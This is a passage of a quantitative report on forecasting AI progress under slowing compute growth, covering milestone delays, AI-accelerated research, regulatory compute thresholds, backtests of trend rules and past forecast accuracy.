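If compute growth falls by half in 2028, a milestone that was due in 2031 arrives in 2034, because the last three years of progress take six. A harder milestone due in 2033 arrives in 2038, and one due in 2027 isn't delayed. Harder milestones slip further because more of the work towards them falls in the slow period. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% has the same effect, since it makes the original due date later.

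The table gives the delay for a switch at the start of 2028, if compute grew fourfold a year before it.

| Compute growth after 2028 | r | Due in 2029 | Due in 2031 | Due in 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 0.66 | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 2-fold | 0.50 | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
| 1.6-fold | 0.34 | 1.9 years | 5.8 years | 9.7 years |
| 1.3-fold | 0.19 | 4.3 years | 12.9 years | 21.4 years |

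The last row shows the effect of flat spending. A forecaster who assumes spending stops growing in 2028 is therefore also predicting that milestones otherwise expected in the early 2030s will be delayed until the 2040s or 2050s, unless something other than compute drives progress.

With a damped trend, some milestones never arrive. If annual growth in log compute shrinks by 20% a year from 2028, all later growth adds up to four years of growth at the old pace. A milestone due in 2031 at the old pace then arrives in early 2034, and the time horizon never quite reaches one due in 2032. This is another reason to damp spending separately from price-performance.

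Much of the delay comes from the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experiments. If algorithms instead improved 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, effective compute would grow 14-fold a year before the switch and 7-fold after it, so r would be ln 7/ln 14 = 0.74. The milestone due in 2031 would slip by 1.1 years instead of three.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are too uncertain to decide between these cases. The 3.5-fold figure comes from Whitfill and colleagues, whose 95% interval runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Epoch AI notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that help more as training runs grow. If so, algorithmic progress would slow when compute growth slows, even if researchers could run all the experiments they wanted.

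The formula also leaves out two lags. Algorithmic progress takes some months to respond to a slower supply of experiments, and developers need time to turn new chips into finished models. Capability growth would therefore slow somewhat later than compute growth.

### Evidence from Llama and Qwen

If two quantities both grow exponentially, the ratio of their growth rates is constant whether or not one causes the other. The historical trends therefore can't show that slower compute growth would slow the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues looked for better evidence within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes that share nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in training compute. With A fixed, the theory predicts that the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same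 slope γ in both families.

A shared slope fit the 30 data points fairly well, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean perfectly straight lines with identical slopes. The lines flattened slightly at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest models with little data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that would have produced the same training loss (the model's prediction error), which raised the R² to 0.949. The estimated slope of 0.454 means ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long, if algorithms stay the same.

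This is modest support for the rule. The test covers four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, both much weaker than current models. Most of the time horizons are also indirect, because the researchers inferred Qwen's from scores on other benchmarks. They measured Llama on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. The test also doesn't cover the link from experiments to algorithms, which accounts for almost half of the predicted effect.

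Some flattening remained after the adjustment. A curve that allows γ to fall as compute grows fitted a little better, with an R² of 0.972. If returns do diminish, a slowdown delays milestones more, because each one needs a larger multiple of compute than the last. In that case, the delay for tasks that take a person one week rises from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues therefore call their main delays a lower bound if there is some flattening.

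### The projected dates, and what newer data do to them

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's September 2025 spending projection, which includes a slowdown from about 2028. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at the rate it did from 2018 to 2025. Under these assumptions, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the old trend. As with the formula, later milestones are delayed more. At 50% reliability, the one-week milestone slips by two years and the one-month milestone by four, although they are little more than a year apart at the old pace.

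Time horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month trend, doubling about every four months over 2024 and 2025, and every three months in 2025 alone, according to *METR Time Horizons*. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours with 50% reliability and 70 minutes with 80%. The table extends both figures to one month of work, or 167 hours. As before, the slowdown halves growth from the start of 2028.

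| One-month tasks | Doubling time | On trend | With the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% reliability | 7 months | Spring 2028 | Late summer 2028 |
| 50% reliability | 4 months | Mid-2027 | Mid-2027 |
| 80% reliability | 7 months | Spring 2030 | Summer 2032 |
| 80% reliability | 4 months | Mid-2028 | Around the end of 2028 |

At the newer pace, AI systems reach the one-month milestone at 50% reliability before the slowdown begins, so the same formula no longer gives a four-year delay. It would still give a long delay for much harder milestones, such as tasks that take a person several years.

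OpenAI's later spending plans don't bring the slowdown forward by much. Even if its data centre power grows 2.5-fold in 2027 instead of threefold, its compute would still grow at 86% of its earlier rate, with chips becoming 1.28 times as efficient each year. That delays a milestone by about two months for each remaining year of progress. The larger drop comes later, when the top developers' compute can grow no faster than the world's. If growth then falls from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, as in the first row of the earlier table, each remaining year of progress takes about six months longer.

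The faster trend is also a problem for the theory. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year, and compute growth hasn't sped up nearly enough to explain that. *METR Time Horizons* concludes that capability depends less on compute than people thought, because developers can find new methods, such as larger-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful attempts), that use only a fraction of training compute. These gains can run out, and *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026–27.

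Better data may not settle the matter soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A forecast that uses time horizons for its milestones could lose that measure before the slowdown arrives.

### Can AI researchers make up for missing compute?

Whitfill and colleagues treat experiments as the only input to better algorithms. This assumption excludes the contribution of AI systems that do AI research, which many forecasters consider the most likely way to break the link between capability and compute. If such systems kept finding better algorithms, and those algorithms produced better AI researchers, capability could grow quickly on a fixed stock of chips. People in the field call the extreme version of this a software-only singularity.

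There is now evidence that AI speeds up research. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic, using internal performance data and about 15 staff interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

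According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is the headline estimate of the acceleration, but estimates ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4-fold when the data included models from other companies. METR also saw no significant bottleneck, in compute or anything else, for the following 12 months, though its view changed several times during the study. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

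Even so, an acceleration of this size came earlier than most people expected. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute growth would accelerate threefold by 2029, and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) gave 8%.

The reply is that AI researchers need experiments too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing their ideas. Training compute could then grow at its usual pace while experimental compute grew faster. Tadepalli uses the formula:

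software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute stays fixed, doubling the pace of progress requires 3.5 times as much effective labour (2^(1/0.55)). Thomas Kwa guessed the same figure in a July 2026 note for METR. If compute also doubles, labour only needs to double, and it contributes 55% of the gain. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic then falls from 80% to under half.

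Staff reports fit METR's account somewhat better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. In Tadepalli's formula, four times the labour gives 4^0.55 = 2.1 times the pace with no extra compute. But people often overestimate how much AI helps them, and if the true figure were twofold, compute could still have contributed a lot. Anthropic hasn't published the data on experimental compute that would settle the question.

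A long forecast depends on whether AI labour could keep progress going after compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues include human researchers in one version of their model, where labour has a weight of 0.67 in algorithmic progress and staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, and the delay shrinks from three years to about two and a half.

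Adding AI researchers to that version changes the result much more. If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, effective research labour would have to grow 6.7-fold a year, or almost 11-fold with Tadepalli's weights, to keep the time horizon on its old path. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from reported gains among engineers that each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index has raised research productivity by about 9%. At 14 points a year, productivity would grow 3.3-fold a year, and effective research labour would grow 5.3-fold once staff growth is included. This would offset most of the slowdown and shrink the three-year delay to between three and seven months.

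That calculation is optimistic for two reasons. AI researchers run on chips, so a compute shortage would limit how many a company could use. The calculation also assumes that enough extra labour can always replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tested this assumption with data on AI companies and got opposite results from two models. In its baseline model, compute and labour substitute for each other easily. In the other model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, they hardly substitute, so extra AI labour would achieve very little without extra compute.

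If compute growth only halves, current evidence is therefore consistent with a delay of a few months or of three years. The length of the delay depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. AI labour can make much more progress with a fixed supply of chips if methods that work in small models usually work in large ones, but not if researchers have to test them near full size.

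Cunningham and colleagues also calculate the conditions under which progress would speed up with no growth in compute or staff. Better algorithms slow later research by using up the easiest ideas, but speed it up by making AI systems more capable. For the speedup to outweigh the slowdown, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, compared with about 9% now. Progress would therefore gradually slow if compute stopped growing today. But the 9% figure has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that it will reach 15% in the near future.

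### A smaller delay in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model includes both AI researchers and a compute slowdown. It starts from METR time horizons and predicts when AI will be able to do all the programming at a leading AI company. With one forecaster's median settings, a comparable milestone moved from January 2027 in the group's previous model to December 2031. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounts for only about one year of the roughly five-year delay. Another year comes from counting experimental compute as an input to research, which the previous model didn't do. About two years come from a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation, and the rest comes from other changes in the settings.

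Compute matters less in this model than in the projections of Whitfill and colleagues, partly because the model assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. Much of the growth then comes late and quickly, so a slowdown causes a shorter delay. Under another forecaster's settings, replacing that assumption with steady exponential growth moves the date from 2029 to 2034. If the time horizon also doubles every four months, the date is 2030. Changing the growth assumption alone therefore moves the date several times as far as the group's revision of compute and staff.

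In the model, a compute slowdown still matters if it comes after AI has taken over all the research. In the median case, if AI systems improved only at choosing and interpreting experiments, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster instead.

Later work has updated these dates mainly using evidence other than compute. The AI Futures Project's 2026 revision, for example, has no new compute forecast. METR's *Notes* lists a simpler, eight-parameter version of the model by Kwa, from February 2026, which predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Both forecasts came before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which points to earlier dates.

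### How many models cross a regulatory threshold

Some laws apply to AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and a US export rule issued in January 2025 used 10²⁶. Regulators need to know how many models they will have to supervise, and that number also depends on how long compute keeps growing.

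When the milestone is the amount of compute used to train a single frontier model, the delay formula applies without any theory of how compute affects capability. Suppose the compute used in the largest training run reached 10²⁷ FLOP in October 2026 and grows fivefold a year. It passes 10²⁸ in early 2028 and 10²⁹ in the second half of 2029. If growth halves at the start of 2028, the first date slips by two or three months and the second by about 20 months.

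Counting all the models above a threshold requires more assumptions. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) project the world's AI compute, set aside 30–40% of it for training released models, and divide that among large and small models as developers did from 2017 to 2023. To project total compute, they average two annual growth rates: the 6.3-fold growth of training compute in their data and the 3.4-fold growth implied by Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*. They give Dean's figure three times as much weight, which yields 4.1-fold growth a year.

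They expect 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148) by the end of 2028. They call the weighting subjective and repeat the forecast with other weightings. The table shows their median counts for the end of 2028.

| Growth in AI compute | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ | Above 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7-fold a year | 150 | 64 | 15 | 0 |
| 4.1-fold | 165 | 81 | 27 | 3 |
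| 4.9-fold | 195 | 101 | 41 | 8 |

Over four years, the fastest growth rate gives three times as much compute as the slowest. That raises the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP by 30%, and the number above 10²⁷ FLOP by a factor of 2.7. Compute growth matters most for thresholds near the frontier. The models crossing a threshold that the largest models passed years ago come mostly from developers who are catching up, and they can keep doing so after the frontier slows.

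Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects further ahead and varies investment directly. In its median scenario, the cost of the largest training cluster keeps growing roughly threefold a year until 2030, then grows 20% a year. In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction and investment levels off.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Investment growth after 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
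|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | None | 68 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 20% a year | 162 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 30% a year | 310 | 528 |

The investment figures were originally $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch AI lowered them after adding up the electricity that all the projected training runs would need in 2030 and finding the total unreasonable. This check is a simple way to apply a supply limit to a forecast that doesn't model supply.

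Investment explains only part of the ninefold range in the last column. The scenarios also differ in how many notable models developers release each year and in how many of those use nearly as much compute as the largest training run. Epoch AI varied one input at a time and found that investment affected the count above 10²⁶ FLOP less than the total number of models did. Investment makes a clearer difference at 10²⁸ FLOP, where the first model appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median one and 2029 in the conservative one.

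The two forecasts also disagree before any slowdown begins. For the start of 2028, Epoch AI's median is 80 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, while Kumar and Manning's is 47. Epoch AI assumes the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, while Kumar and Manning assume total compute grows 4.1-fold. But even with 4.9-fold growth, Kumar and Manning's count reaches only 59, so most of the gap comes from how each forecast divides compute among models. Both forecasts probably miss many smaller models, because they use a database that includes only notable ones.

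A regulator can avoid most of this uncertainty by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, with almost no change from 2025 to 2028. The 90% interval is still wide, at 7 to 35 models in 2028, because the count depends on how many developers can afford to compete near the frontier.

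## Testing the rules on past data

Capability dates and model counts both depend on which continuation rule a forecaster chooses. So far, the arguments for each rule have come from budgets, supply chains and judgement. Forecasters can also backtest a rule by making a forecast with only the data available at a past date and scoring it against what followed.

### How to run a backtest

1. Choose several past starting dates, such as the start of each year in the record.
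2. For each date, set aside everything that came later and estimate the driver's level and growth rate from the rest.
3. Apply each continuation rule, choosing its settings (damping, ceiling or switch date) before looking at the outcome.
4. Score each forecast one, three, five and ten years ahead by its log error, log₁₀(actual/forecast).
5. Average the sizes of the errors separately for each horizon, and compare them with the errors of a simple baseline, such as a constant level.

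A base-10 log error of 0.3 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of two. Ordinary percentage errors are a poor choice for fast-growing drivers because they favour low forecasts. A forecast ten times too high is off by 900%, while one ten times too low is off by only 90%. Forecasting competitions often use a "symmetric" percentage error instead, but Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) point out in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* that this measure favours forecasts that are too high.

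Forecast errors need a separate average for each horizon because short forecasts greatly outnumber long ones. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) forecasts from every possible starting year to every later year, using the six most recent years of data each time. On a 16-year record, this gives 55 forecasts. Ten of them look one year ahead and only one looks ten years ahead, so a single average would give almost no information about long forecasts.

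Step 2 is the easiest to get wrong. For example, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tests a rule that predicts a technology's cost from its cumulative production, and assumes the forecaster knows future production. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but it makes the forecasts look more accurate than they could have been at the time. A test of the constant-share rule would have the same problem if it used world output figures from later years.

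### A backtest on training compute

Epoch AI has published a simple check of this kind, starting from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4× to 5× a year from that point gives 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023 and 4–8 × 10²⁵ for December 2023. GPT-4, released that March, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Gemini Ultra, released that December, used about 5 × 10²⁵.

The match is close, but the growth rates came from data up to May 2024, which included both models. Epoch AI therefore repeated the estimate using only models released before June 2020. Among those, compute had grown 3.2× a year for notable models overall and 6.9× for frontier models (those among the ten largest when released), so a forecaster in 2020 would have faced a much wider range.

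The test below extends this check to more starting dates and more rules. The calculation is original to this report and uses Epoch AI's estimates. Each forecast starts from the largest known training run of its time and applies the growth rate for notable models estimated from earlier data: 3.2× a year in 2020, 4× in 2023 and 4.1× in 2025. The damped trend uses φ = 0.8 a year.

| Start | Outcome | Months ahead | Actual growth | Constant growth rate | Damped trend |
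|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 9 | 2.5× | 2.8× | 2.4× |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Grok 3 | 14 | 9.2× | 5.0× | 3.6× |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 2× | 5.8× | 4× |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-4 | 34 | 67× | 27× | 8.8× |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 20× | 51× | 13× |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-6 Astra | 43 | 50× | 140× | 21× |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Grok 4 | 61 | 1,700× | 370× | 23× |

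These models don't provide a ten-year test, but older data allow a rough one. By 2010, training compute had been doubling about every 20 months for decades. Extrapolating that trend would have predicted 64-fold growth by 2020. Compute instead grew about 3.2× a year, or about 110,000-fold over the decade.

The next table adds two more rules and shows the typical error at each range. An entry of 3 means the forecasts were typically too high or too low by a factor of three.

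| Rule | About 1 year (3 tests) | About 3 years (3 tests) | About 5 years (1 test) | 10 years (1 test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth rate | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 1,800 |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 71 | 25,000 |
| Doubling every 20 months | 2.3 | 11 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Constant level | 3.6 | 41 | 1,700 | 110,000 |

Extending the recent growth rate does best or ties for best at every range. Holding compute at its current level does worst, and keeping it a constant share of the economy would have done almost as badly. The table omits hard caps and logistic curves because compute was far below any plausible ceiling for most of the period, so they would have given nearly the same forecasts as constant growth.

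However, whether constant growth or damping does better depends on the starting growth rate. If the 2020 forecasts start from the 6.9× rate for frontier models, constant growth is 11 times too high after five years and the damped trend is 9 times too low. With that starting rate, the damped trend becomes the better rule at about three years, with a typical error of 1.8 compared with 3.0. Milder damping, with φ = 0.9, would have come within about 25% of Grok 4. The test therefore supports extending the trend for three to five years, perhaps with light damping, but can't determine how much damping to use.

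All the rules failed when forecasting ten years ahead because deep learning made compute grow faster than before. A forecaster worried about a slowdown learns little from that one case except that a trend can break in either direction.

### Why the AI record settles so little

The modern record covers only a few years, which barely constrains a growth rate. Epoch AI estimated that the compute of notable models grew 4.4× a year from February 2022 to May 2024, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 11.8×. Compounded over five years, the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of about 30,000.

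Three of the seven tests also share the same outcome, GPT-6 Astra, so the result depends heavily on a single estimate of that model's training compute, almost 10²⁷ FLOP. If another developer had secretly trained a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026, the constant-growth forecast would have been within 20% in all three tests.

Farmer and Lafond deal with overlap by simulating the whole test. They generate many artificial series with a known trend and known noise, make the same overlapping forecasts on each one, and record the size of the errors. They can then see whether the errors in the real data are unusual. A forecaster could use this method to estimate how often constant growth would beat damping by luck in seven overlapping tests.

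Revised data are another problem. Between its 2022 and 2024 analyses, Epoch AI tripled the number of compute estimates in its database and changed its definition of a frontier model. The new definition made measured frontier growth noticeably faster. The 3.2× and 6.9× rates leave out models released after May 2020, but they are based on the 2024 database and definitions, which didn't exist in 2020. A strict backtest would need a saved copy of the database from each starting date.

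Even a saved copy of the database would contain some hindsight, because a model can count as notable if its paper has more than 1,000 citations or if it proves historically important, and both take time. The database may omit a large model that had little influence but will include a small one that started a successful line of research. This probably makes past progress look smoother than it did to people at the time.

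The most serious gap is that the modern series has no completed slowdown. Growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, but only to about 4× a year. No driver's growth has yet fallen from 4× a year to the growth rate of the economy, so backtests on these data can't show which rule works when that happens, and a rule that predicts a slowdown will do worse in every test until one comes.

More data would not necessarily produce a stable ranking of methods either. Castle and colleagues compared methods on 23,000 yearly series and found that the ranking could change when they moved the test period by a few years.

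### Error estimates from 53 other technologies

Many other technologies have longer records. Farmer and Lafond collected the unit costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, and made 6,391 test forecasts up to 20 years ahead. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a forecast should start from the latest observation rather than from a line fitted through the whole record.

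If h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the data, the expected squared error is:

squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

K is the typical size of one year's shock, in natural logarithms. The first term in the last bracket, h, comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second, h²/m, comes from estimating the trend from a limited record. An error in the estimated trend causes a forecast error proportional to h, so the squared error grows with h². The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) corrects for estimating K as well, and matters only when the record is short.

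With m = 15, about the length of the deep learning era, the bracket is:

- 3 + 9/15 = 3.6 for a forecast 3 years ahead
- 15 + 225/15 = 30 for a forecast 15 years ahead

The squared error is 8.3 times as large at 15 years, so the typical error is √8.3 = 2.9 times as large. The two terms are equal when h = m. When h is larger, uncertainty about the trend itself is the larger source of error.

Turning this into a range requires a value for K. Among the AI drivers, chip price-performance is the closest match because it also measures cost. Farmer and Lafond estimate K at 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM memory chips, so 0.3 is a reasonable guess. With the correction factor of 14/12, the typical error is a factor of 1.8 after 3 years and 5.9 after 15 years.

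Those figures are still too small, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond left this out, their predicted squared errors were only about half as large as the real ones. Including it raises the typical errors in the example to factors of 2.2 and 11. Price-performance that improves 32% a year grows 64-fold in 15 years, so an error of a factor of 11 in either direction gives a range from 6-fold to 700-fold.

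In the tests, forecasts also improved as the window of past data grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, the longest for which there was enough data. This is a reason to use the long-run rate of 32% a year for chip price-performance rather than the 49% measured since 2023, at least for a ten-year forecast.

The formula doesn't work for AI capex. The hyperscalers' boom began in 2023 and has produced only about three yearly changes, and the correction factor divides by zero when m = 3. Quarterly figures would improve the estimate of K but barely improve the estimate of the trend, which depends on how many years the record covers.

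Most importantly, the formula assumes noise around a stable trend and doesn't allow for a break. If capex growth fell from 70% a year to zero, a constant-growth forecast would be 14 times too high after five years, however small the yearly shocks had been. The real cost data contain some breaks, which Farmer and Lafond conclude were too small or too rare to make the forecasts useless. But they dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement over the full record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start of those records couldn't have known which technologies to leave out.

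Spending can't outgrow the economy forever, so the formula gives only a minimum width for its range. The rest of the width has to come from the distribution of switch dates.

### Damped trends in forecasting competitions

The main evidence for damping comes from tests on large collections of business, economic and population series. In 1985, Gardner and McKenzie tested a forecasting method with and without damping on 1,001 series. The table shows the average percentage error.

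| Steps ahead | Damped trend | Undamped trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% |
| All horizons | 16.2% | 18.1% |

Damping helped more for forecasts more steps ahead, but a step is one year, quarter or month, depending on the series, and only the monthly series go beyond eight steps. The yearly forecasts stop at six years. The gain was also smaller for a typical series. The overall median error was 8.4% with damping and 8.8% without, so much of the benefit came from avoiding a few very large errors.

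Damping made almost no difference on the yearly series, which are the closest to AI data. In Gardner and McKenzie's smaller sample of 111 series, most of the yearly ones had a strong trend. The fitting procedure damped only about 20% of the yearly ones, and average accuracy was about the same as without damping.

Later competitions gave damping more support. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted the method to the 3,003 series of the M3 competition. The fit included some damping in 70% or 84% of all series, depending on how they estimated the initial trend. For the yearly series alone, their results imply 57% or 71%. The average error over all series and horizons was between 13.5% and 13.8%. The high rates of damping suggest that fading trends are common, though they don't prove that damping improved the yearly forecasts.

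*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) describes the next competition, M4, as an attempt to replicate the earlier results with many more series and newer methods. M4 had 100,000 series, but its yearly forecasts again stopped at six years. Castle and colleagues list damping first among five principles that successful methods in these competitions tend to follow.

They also tested a very simple version that halves the average past growth rate. Its average error over six years on the yearly M3 series was 16.1%, compared with 16.7% in their tests for Theta, the method that won M3. Theta also halves the trend, but measures it in units per year instead of as a percentage. For data that grow by percentages, then, damping the growth rate works at least as well as damping the yearly increase.

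These results may not apply well to AI, because the competition series grow so slowly. Castle and colleagues reproduced the main features of the yearly M4 data with simulated series that grow about 3% a year. If a forecaster halves a 3% growth rate and the trend continues, a six-year forecast will be about 9% too low. If the forecaster instead cuts fourfold annual growth to twofold, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 64, which makes it useless.

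Gardner and McKenzie saw a mild form of this in a commercial system that damped every series. When a series had a strong trend, its forecasts fell well below the data at long horizons. The damped forecast from GPT-3 to Grok 4 is an extreme case, at 71 times too low.

The technology data are closer to AI in this respect, and they don't support heavy damping. Farmer and Lafond extended each trend without damping and found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though they had much less data there. Forecasts of chip price-performance therefore need little or no damping over ten years. The reason to damp forecasts of AI spending is that spending has limits, and the competition results can't be used to set φ for it.

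### Tests that need no long record

Since old data can't settle the choice, forecasters have to set up new tests. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its methods against. A forecast for 2035 can help fill this gap within a year or two if it includes dated predictions for the years in between.

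Three rules give the following predictions for the largest known training run, starting from 10²⁷ FLOP in October 2026 and recent growth of 5× a year.

| Rule | October 2027 | October 2028 | October 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth rate | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.8 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 2.3 × 10²⁸ |
| Doubling every 20 months | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |

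In the backtest, constant-growth forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.8 after about one year and 2.6 after about three. The constant-growth and 20-month-doubling forecasts differ by a factor of 3.3 in October 2027, so that year's largest run will give some evidence about which is more accurate. The constant-growth and damped-trend forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.4 in 2027 but more than 5 in 2029, so a forecaster has to wait about three years to choose between them.

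Forecasters should name the source they will use to check the prediction. Hyperscaler capex is a safer choice of metric than training compute because it appears in quarterly filings, while developers mostly keep their training compute secret.

All forecasts with a switch date of 2028 or later predict the same capex until then, so interim predictions of capex can't separate them. Indicators that move earlier can. The largest data centres take up to two years to build. If the computing power that comes online is to stop growing in 2029, the amount under construction should stop growing in 2027 or 2028. The right indicator depends on why the forecaster expects a slowdown:

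- For a date that rests on affordability, AI spending as a share of world output.
- For a date that rests on financing, the gap between the hyperscalers' capex and their operating cash flow, and the terms on which they can borrow.
- For a date that rests on chip supply, the number of EUV machines in operation and AI's share of their output.

The forecaster has to choose these indicators, and the values that would count as a surprise, in advance. Otherwise it is too easy to find an indicator that fits the original forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend such concrete triggers for governments. For example, if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, planners who had assumed slow progress would have to reconsider. Sarma and colleagues also warn that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a trigger based on a benchmark needs a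 named replacement for that benchmark.

The last step is to decide beforehand what a miss will change. A single miss usually justifies little more than a new starting level, because a delayed data centre or one unusually large model can cause it. Castle and colleagues correct cautiously by adding half of the latest error to the next forecast and capping the error they count at twice its usual size. On yearly data, this slightly but consistently improved forecasts one year ahead. Several misses in the same direction are a reason to change the growth rate. The switch date should move when the indicator behind it moves, or when the date passes and growth continues.

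Probabilities make the size of that move less arbitrary. Take the earlier example of three possible switch dates, with fourfold growth in compute before the switch and 1.3-fold growth after it. Suppose that compute grows 3.5-fold in 2029, and that forecasts one year ahead are typically wrong by a factor of two. Growth of 3.5-fold is 2.7 times as likely if the switch hasn't happened as if it has. Multiplying each probability by its likelihood and rescaling the total to 100% gives:

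| Switch date | Before | After one year of 3.5-fold growth | After two such years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| 2031 | 40% | 54% | 61% |
| 2035 | 20% | 27% | 31% |

One year of fast growth halves the chance that the slowdown began in 2028. The last column treats the two years as independent evidence, but they rarely are, because chips that companies ordered before a slowdown can keep arriving for a year or more. The true chance that the slowdown began in 2028 would therefore be between 8% and 20%.

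## How earlier long-range forecasts turned out

Checking a forecast against interim results takes years, but enough time has passed to judge several older ones. Some projected fast growth for too long, and others projected an end to it too early.

### Growth extended too long

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.6-fold a year. They thought the trend could well continue in the short term but made no forecast for the 2020s. The table projects constant growth from AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing system that used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2017.

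| Date | Trend prediction (FLOP) | Largest or leading model | Prediction too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 9 × 10²⁵ | GPT-3, 3 × 10²³ | 300 times |
| March 2023 | 9 × 10²⁸ | GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ | 4,500 times |
| July 2025 | 2.7 × 10³¹ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | 55,000 times |

At Grok 4's cost per operation, the training run predicted for 2025 would have cost about $27 trillion, close to the annual GDP of the United States.

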